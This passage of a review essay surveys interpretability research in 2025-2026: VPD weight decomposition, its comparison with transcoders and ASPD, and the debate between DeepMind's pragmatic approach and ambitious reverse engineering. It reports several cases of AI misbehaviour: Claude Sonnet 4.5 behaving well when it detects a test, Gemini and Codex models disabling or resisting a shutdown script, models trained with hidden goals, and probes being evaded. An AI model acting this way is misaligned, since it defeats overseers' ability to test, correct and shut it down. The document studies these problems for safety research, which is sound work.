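The 2026 version added the adversarial search and the penalty on parts that matter at many tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their language model, which hold about 28 million weights. VPD could have used up to 38,912 parts but used just under 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, matter at each token.

This description is compact by the standards of the field. The parts in use take between 15 and 38 million numbers to write down, depending on which matrices they belong to, so they are about as large as the weights they describe, whereas Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small was many times larger than the model. However, the VPD figure excludes the network that assigns the importance scores.

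The parts reproduce the model's predictions less well when fewer of them run:

| Which parts run | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

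When only the important parts run, the correct token typically gets about a fifth less probability than in the full model. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features produced a model that performed like one given 10% of GPT-4's training. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but VPD replaced every layer except the token tables.

Adversarial removal does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, so the 320-step searches made the model much worse than random guessing. The decomposition doesn't fully meet its third requirement.

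Bushnaq and colleagues think it could do much better, but they don't want complete robustness. An adversary can add up small amounts of interference from otherwise idle circuits, much as worst-case errors accumulated in the proofs about the max-of-K network. Ruling this out entirely could exclude explanations good enough for every practical purpose. They don't know how much robustness they need to safely combine explanations of separate sentences.

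### Compared with transcoders

When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, with units counted in three different ways. This was partly because VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. The advantage disappeared when both had the same objective, though the transcoders then did worse when tested on other objectives.

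To compare how readable the units are, the researchers gave a language model several passages where a unit was active and one where it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

VPD was clearly better at avoiding the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used nearly all the extra features. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times its usual size, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. This matters for a complete account because it suggests that the number of parts reflects the model and not just the size of the dictionary.

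### Attention across several heads

A model can spread one attention operation over several heads, though most studies treat each head as a unit. A VPD part covers the query or key weights of all six heads in a layer, so it can capture the whole operation. The score a head gives an earlier token is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part. Researchers can delete one pair's term and see what attention remains. This partly fills a gap in circuit tracing, in which researchers take attention as given.

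In one layer, a query part and a key part direct attention to the last few tokens, and both matter at nearly every token. Their effect is strongest in the head that standard measures would label a previous token head. But removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence is weak.

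The same query part also works with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries, at different distances in different heads. A more specialized pair responds when a verb such as "is" or "seems" follows "it". This pair is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of parts that would make this prediction on its own, and found a set of six. They form two readable paths. One uses attention to carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

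When the researchers also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial removal of the other parts, the set grew to 150:

| What happens to the other parts | Probability of "her" with 6 parts | Probability of "her" with 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Shrunk at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Shrunk adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is already a reason for caution because the full model gives it a much lower one.

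This result casts doubt on many published circuits, since most methods for finding them don't include an adversarial test. Wang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their GPT-2 circuit when a search chose which heads to remove. The problem also appears without an adversary, which might exaggerate it by exploiting interference. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing one layer's attention output parts from the full model lowered this to 0.015. But removing the same parts from the larger set for this prediction left the probability near 1 as long as the unimportant parts were all switched off, so the simpler test didn't reveal that the model relies on the removed parts.

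The researchers didn't try to explain all 150 parts in the "princess" example. Their account of the two main paths is about as readable as a good attribution graph, but they leave the rest of the computation as a list of parts with partly understood roles.

### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a part isolates one mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Several parts in one MLP matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of these parts with the direction that raises the logit of the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

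They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained correction to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and in other text. LoRA trained on only 10 examples still had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons, but more in other text.

The edit supports the claim that this part has a specific function. The researchers chose emoticons because a few parts seemed to deal only with them, so the edit is weaker evidence about the decomposition as a whole.

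### What the parts don't explain

The researchers didn't decompose the table of token vectors, which holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and they studied only a handful of behaviours. More importantly, their graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone. A full explanation would have to describe how parts combine inside the MLPs' non-linear functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on that.

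A reader replying to the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that VPD looks for parts that matter at few tokens, whereas the circuits behind something like deception might be active at many. One of the researchers answered that VPD still found the parts for attending to recent tokens, which matter at almost every token. But VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token.

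### Larger models

The announcement described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says larger models will probably need further changes to the method. One difficulty is the compute required, since every step of the adversarial search means running the model again.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They used a similar odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20. They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature, and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. An edit score of 1 is no better than removing random parts:

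| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Edit score, VPD | Edit score, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

These results come from the developers of a rival method, and the edit score uses features from a sparse autoencoder, which may favour ASPD. But it is hard to dismiss that VPD scored at chance level on the two largest models, and ignoring low importance scores didn't help. VPD had worked on toy networks with known answers and then on a small language model, but this evidently didn't guarantee that it would work on larger ones.

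ASPD learns activation features and weight parts together, so that each part runs only when its feature is active. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, not the model's final output. Cao and colleagues used it to split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They found parts for several steps of the indirect object circuit, and removing one query part and one key part largely suppressed the attention of an S-inhibition head. Other parts were too coarse. For example, one part was for the token after any name, but the circuit needs one for the token after "John".

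Those parts take about a billion numbers to write down, 12 times as many as the matrices contain. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Without that requirement, an explanation of one sentence may stop working when researchers combine it with an explanation of another.

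## Google DeepMind's change of course and the replies to it

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The main author was Neel Nanda, who had led the modular-addition study. Under its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, the team picks problems that bear on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It accepts partial understanding if that is enough to help.

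Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it behaved well when it noticed. Jack Lindsey's team countered this with a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers make one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and taking the difference between the activations. If the activations are (3, 1) on a prompt about a test and (1, 1) on a prompt about real use, the vector is (2, 0). When the team subtracted such a vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

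The researchers got this result without knowing how the model recognizes tests. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the field had worked on for years, did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts. But the 8% is hard to interpret without more understanding because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, the vector could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then cause some of the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. The team doubts that this happened here.

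### Why the team changed course

The team was disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including its own. Interpretability had produced real discoveries, such as features that seem to track whether a language model can recall facts about a person or place. Changing their strength can make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or the reverse. But each discovery covered a small part of a model, and complete reverse engineering still looked far off. Self-repair spoiled ablation experiments. The reconstruction errors of SAEs showed no sign of going away, and they weren't just noise, because larger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts in them. Models built to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Frontier models also now reason at length and use tools over many steps, so the algorithm to be explained is far larger than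 the one behind a single next-word prediction.

The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also improve its performance. Researchers have succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the tail. Several of the cases so far fit this view. For instance, Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret two paths behind the word "her", but they listed most of the 150 parts of the sturdier explanation without interpreting them.

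AI models had also changed. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but they rarely saw this before 2025. Models now also show signs of scheming and of gaming their rewards, so researchers can study these problems directly. Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model with a deliberately implanted problem, and check whether a method finds it.

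### Measuring progress on proxy tasks

A proxy task is a task researchers can measure on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a goal for future models. The team came to insist on proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. It had compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody could say how much a better but still imperfect score mattered. The team learned more from trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, says that researchers fool themselves very easily and that even a true insight may be useless.

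Proxy tasks can measure understanding as well as control. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who hadn't been told the goal to find it. A prediction also counts as a proxy task if it follows from an explanation and could turn out wrong. Olah and colleagues had proposed much the same test in 2020. DeepMind adds that researchers should validate a finding by its effect on the model's behaviour, not only in interpretability's own terms. Finding a feature that affects the output and seems, from its examples, to represent tests is weak evidence. It is better evidence if steering the model with a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often it resorts to blackmail.

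The team admits that a proxy can mislead. In the hidden-goal exercise, researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search could largely reveal the goal. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they investigated no further. But the Gemini result did not predict how other models would behave. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's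 Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. DeepMind guesses that coding models treat the script as a puzzle, but couldn't check because the models are closed.

### What the team concedes

The team says it can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would succeed with more time and investment. It describes such work as one bet among several, and doesn't call it useless or want it to stop. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs. The team answers "Maybe?" to the objection that it is just giving up. It agrees that it is, in a strictly technical sense, but thinks AGI can go well without near-complete reverse engineering.

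The Google DeepMind team's recommendation is about what the next researcher should work on, which depends on what others are already doing. The team believes that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to tell how many are attempting full reverse engineering. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks too few people are trying to fully understand slightly complex models. If ARC is right, there is little reason to move people out of that work.

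More controversially, DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as it judges everything else. It would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably did better than simple ones. But under this rule researchers might abandon a method too early, because a method can help them understand how a model works years before the method beats a simple baseline on any task.

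### A terabyte in a paragraph

Others think the ambitious goal can't be achieved. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that no part has alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

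Their argument about size is more exact. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to work with might take up a kilobyte. If a model could be compressed by this factor of at least a billion without losing anything important, the model itself could probably be vastly smaller. A short explanation therefore has to leave out exceptions. But much of a model's complexity is needed to handle exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a general version of this position, in which faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless to people.

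This rules out an explanation that fits in a paragraph, but few researchers in ambitious interpretability expect one. Programmers divide software into parts when it is too large for anyone to hold in mind, and ARC allows explanations about as long as the network's list of parameters. The point about exceptions is harder to answer. For example, SAEs are least stable on rare features.

The comparison with weather is weaker, because researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat any calculation exactly, while forecasters can't measure every molecule in the atmosphere. The number of interactions in a network is still enormous, however.

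Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, published by AI Frontiers, also points to a poor track record. One fair example is from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model uses for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The article also cites saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network. These maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers, but they were never meant to describe a mechanism, and Barez and colleagues treat them as a separate branch of interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the parts, which in practice is close to much of what DeepMind now does.

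*The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its actual environment. ARC's estimates for wide random networks are an exception, since they outperform sampling by a large margin. For trained networks, though, ARC has not yet progressed beyond 432 parameters. Researchers also learn less from running a system that behaves differently in tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

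### Structure that nobody has found

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after DeepMind's announcement. The reader who replied that no answer about a model is certain without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in it also considered a weaker goal. Ambitious researchers might argue that they can still make answers much more reliable than pragmatic methods can, even if not certain. The reader had once been more optimistic about this, but thought that self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer make it hard in practice. The reader also wondered why researchers who retreat to this weaker goal wouldn't call their work pragmatic.

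Hidden structure of this kind exists, and an adversarial search used it to overturn the six-part explanation of "her". But the objection depends on a person having to rule out every hidden structure, and a computer can sometimes do this instead. The proofs by Gross and colleagues held regardless of what else was in the network, and nobody had to keep the whole network in mind. No comparable proof exists for a large language model, so the objection holds there for now. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because their results seem more likely to apply to very different future systems.

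### Gao's debugger

Gao thinks the possible payoff of full understanding justifies the attempt. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging with print statements, where a programmer makes the program display a few values and guesses at the rest. Each run adds a little information, but the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows what the program is doing, and programmers who switch to one often discover that they had been making false assumptions.

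Work on small networks supports the comparison with a debugger. During grokking, measures based on the mechanism showed an algorithm forming while the test loss barely changed. Studying the bracket-counting circuit helped researchers find mistakes in the model's output that few people would have looked for. For large models, an equivalent of the debugger is still mostly a hope, and methods closer to print statements sometimes work well. For example, DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what the model wrote.

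Gao also wants knowledge that outlasts current models, because he thinks AGI will probably look very different from them. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by changing settings until it ran, and he says researchers already know that many pragmatic methods will eventually break. DeepMind, by contrast, expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models. Ambitious results may not last either, since whole algorithms found in small networks have mostly not carried over to large ones. An explanation of why a safety method works might last longer than an explanation of how one model adds numbers.

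Gao responds directly to DeepMind on measurement. Researchers can write a description of a feature, use it to predict the feature's activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and check whether the model's performance holds up. They can also test circuits with causal scrubbing. He argues that the zero scores on the strictest versions of such tests leave plenty of room to measure progress.

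That conclusion is too quick, because a test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better. Day-to-day progress has to be measured on weaker tests, and it is unclear how much a better score on a weak test is worth, which was also DeepMind's problem with SAEs. Gao's best evidence of progress is that circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity have shrunk from over two dozen attention heads to about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, under a slightly stricter test. However, the smaller circuits come from models trained to have them. Gao also thinks researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests unless the field rewards rigour, because a stricter test makes a new result look no more impressive than an old one.

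### Signals that wear out

Another reply to Gao's essay argues that many pragmatic methods are inherently limited because they find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimize against it. If a company trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have stopped being deceptive, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe misses. The probe's reading is the same in both cases. The signal stays reliable for longer if researchers use it only to choose between training methods. If they understood the mechanism, they could correct the cause, and the signal might also be harder to evade. Another reader added that, in the worst case, an AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to detect.

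DeepMind accepts part of this and warns against optimizing too hard for any proxy. One of its techniques is to start a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let the model continue. A reader of the announcement predicted that the technique will work less well as models become more aware of such tricks.

It seems right that optimizing against a signal tends to destroy it, but we can only guess whether ambitious methods would hold up better. Barez and colleagues think a capable model could also learn to spread a computation over many components or use circuits that resist analysis. They see no clear end to such an arms race.

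### Has pragmatic interpretability given up on science?

One reader of DeepMind's announcement thought that asking how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The reader also feared that pragmatic interpretability, which aims to engineer safer models, might mostly produce evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI even if nobody understands intelligence from first principles.

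David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares interpretability research to glassmaking in Venice. Around 1600, the craftsmen of Murano were making spectacles, which were practical and very valuable. In 1609 Galileo made a telescope from Murano glass and used it to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence.

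A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to help answer the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the post to mention the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The corrected story is weaker evidence against DeepMind's position, because DeepMind also wants curiosity to lead to claims that observation can test. Stories about Galileo and Newton also leave out the curious people who found nothing.

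The main disagreement is about how long researchers should explore before testing their findings on a task. DeepMind suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that validates the findings, and extending the time at most once. Yet its announcement describes a project in which researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the assistant's persona, which led to tests of whether strengthening it makes a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had started from a task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team, which works in this exploratory way, to good judgement and early access to new models, and doesn't expect most researchers to have the same advantages.

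### Facts and priorities

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers don't know whether the messy part of a large model has an explanation that anyone could find, how closely the first dangerous systems will resemble current ones, or how soon models will learn to evade probes and steering. On the first question, the evidence so far supports DeepMind's pessimism about existing methods, but it is a much weaker guide to what better methods could do.

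The rest of the disagreement is about priorities, and better evidence might not settle it. Bau thinks people should try to find out what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use. DeepMind's team cares mainly about making AGI go well, and someone with that goal can reasonably give up a complete explanation for a useful partial one. Gao shares the concern with safety but gives more weight to a large benefit that may never come. All of them want some ambitious research to continue, so in practice they disagree about how many people should do it.

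### How much time is left

DeepMind thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful in that period, though it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. A defender of ambitious work, replying to Gao, considered a research programme promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. If AGI is close, there is more reason to use methods that already work, but the more capable systems on which Gao expects many of those methods to fail will also arrive sooner.

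In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was betting strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI. Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was ambitious, because Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That would be at most 3% of the total if, as Amodei thought possible, even a small model contains a billion or more concepts.

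Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced that it has met the target, and its formal goals for 2026 were more modest. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes one, set in February, of using interpretability to learn something meaningful about a model's alignment beyond what behavioural tests reveal. The company had high confidence in the other parts of this goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before its release.

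In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports published with new models, include evidence from it. It also retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. Regular use in assessments is progress, but Anthropic gave no figure for the share of problems that interpretability detects. Detecting most of them would be a success for diagnosis, but it would not completely explain a model. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

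### AI systems as interpretability researchers

If AI systems could do interpretability research themselves, ambitious work might take far less time. The usual automated method for labelling features dates from 2023. One language model is given passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A second model gets only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The description scores higher when these predictions are closer to the real activations. According to Barez and colleagues, newer systems also explain circuits, and some agents choose their own tools and test what happens when they change a model's activations.

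The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which current tools for reading activations gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. Agents can also investigate a model just by prompting it and studying its answers. Results can depend heavily on which language model writes the explanations, as they did with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for individual weights.

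AI has done better at research where success is easy to check and researchers don't have to trust the AI's own account of its work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that autonomous agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Another automated system at Anthropic looked for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. It matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. An AI system also found the counterexample to ARC's conjecture, which a proof checker could confirm.

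Explanations of a model are usually harder to check. Barez and colleagues warn that language models may report only positive results, tell users what they seem to want to hear, or repeat one mistake across every feature they describe. If researchers use the results to improve the models that write the next explanations, the errors can compound. A model might also deliberately mislead researchers. Barez and colleagues propose several safeguards, including having human experts review a random sample of, say, 5% of the explanations. This would detect common errors but would probably miss rare ones. If one dangerous feature among a million has a false description, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

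Strict tests are therefore more valuable when AI does the work. A compact proof must be valid no matter who wrote it, and researchers can use causal scrubbing to reject a wrong explanation even if it sounds convincing. An agent could spend months trying to improve its score on such a test, though it might also find flaws in the test that people had missed. Automation should help ambitious interpretability most where researchers have a score they can trust, but the strictest tests currently work mainly on small networks.

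### Where the field stood in late 2026

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six orientations in interpretability research. The other four are explaining how models develop during training, predicting and controlling that development, training models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis. Barez and colleagues rate ambitious work as slow to produce benefits and hard to scale, but harder for a deceptive model to fool than pragmatic work. That last rating is plausible, but testing it would require a complete explanation of a deceptive large model, which nobody has.

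They recommend pragmatic methods for people who need safety measures soon, and ambitious methods for people who want to guarantee in the long term that a harmful behaviour is absent. Their policy views are closer to DeepMind's. They think companies should generally be free to release AI services that meet well-defined practical standards, with exceptions for high-stakes uses, and should treat interpretability as one safeguard among several.

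The large laboratories haven't settled on one approach. DeepMind's team has changed course, while Anthropic has developed circuit tracing and uses interpretability to assess models before release. OpenAI has published the work on weight-sparse models, though Gao said that his essay was a personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. Barez and colleagues say that many studies assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but that researchers have largely not tested this.
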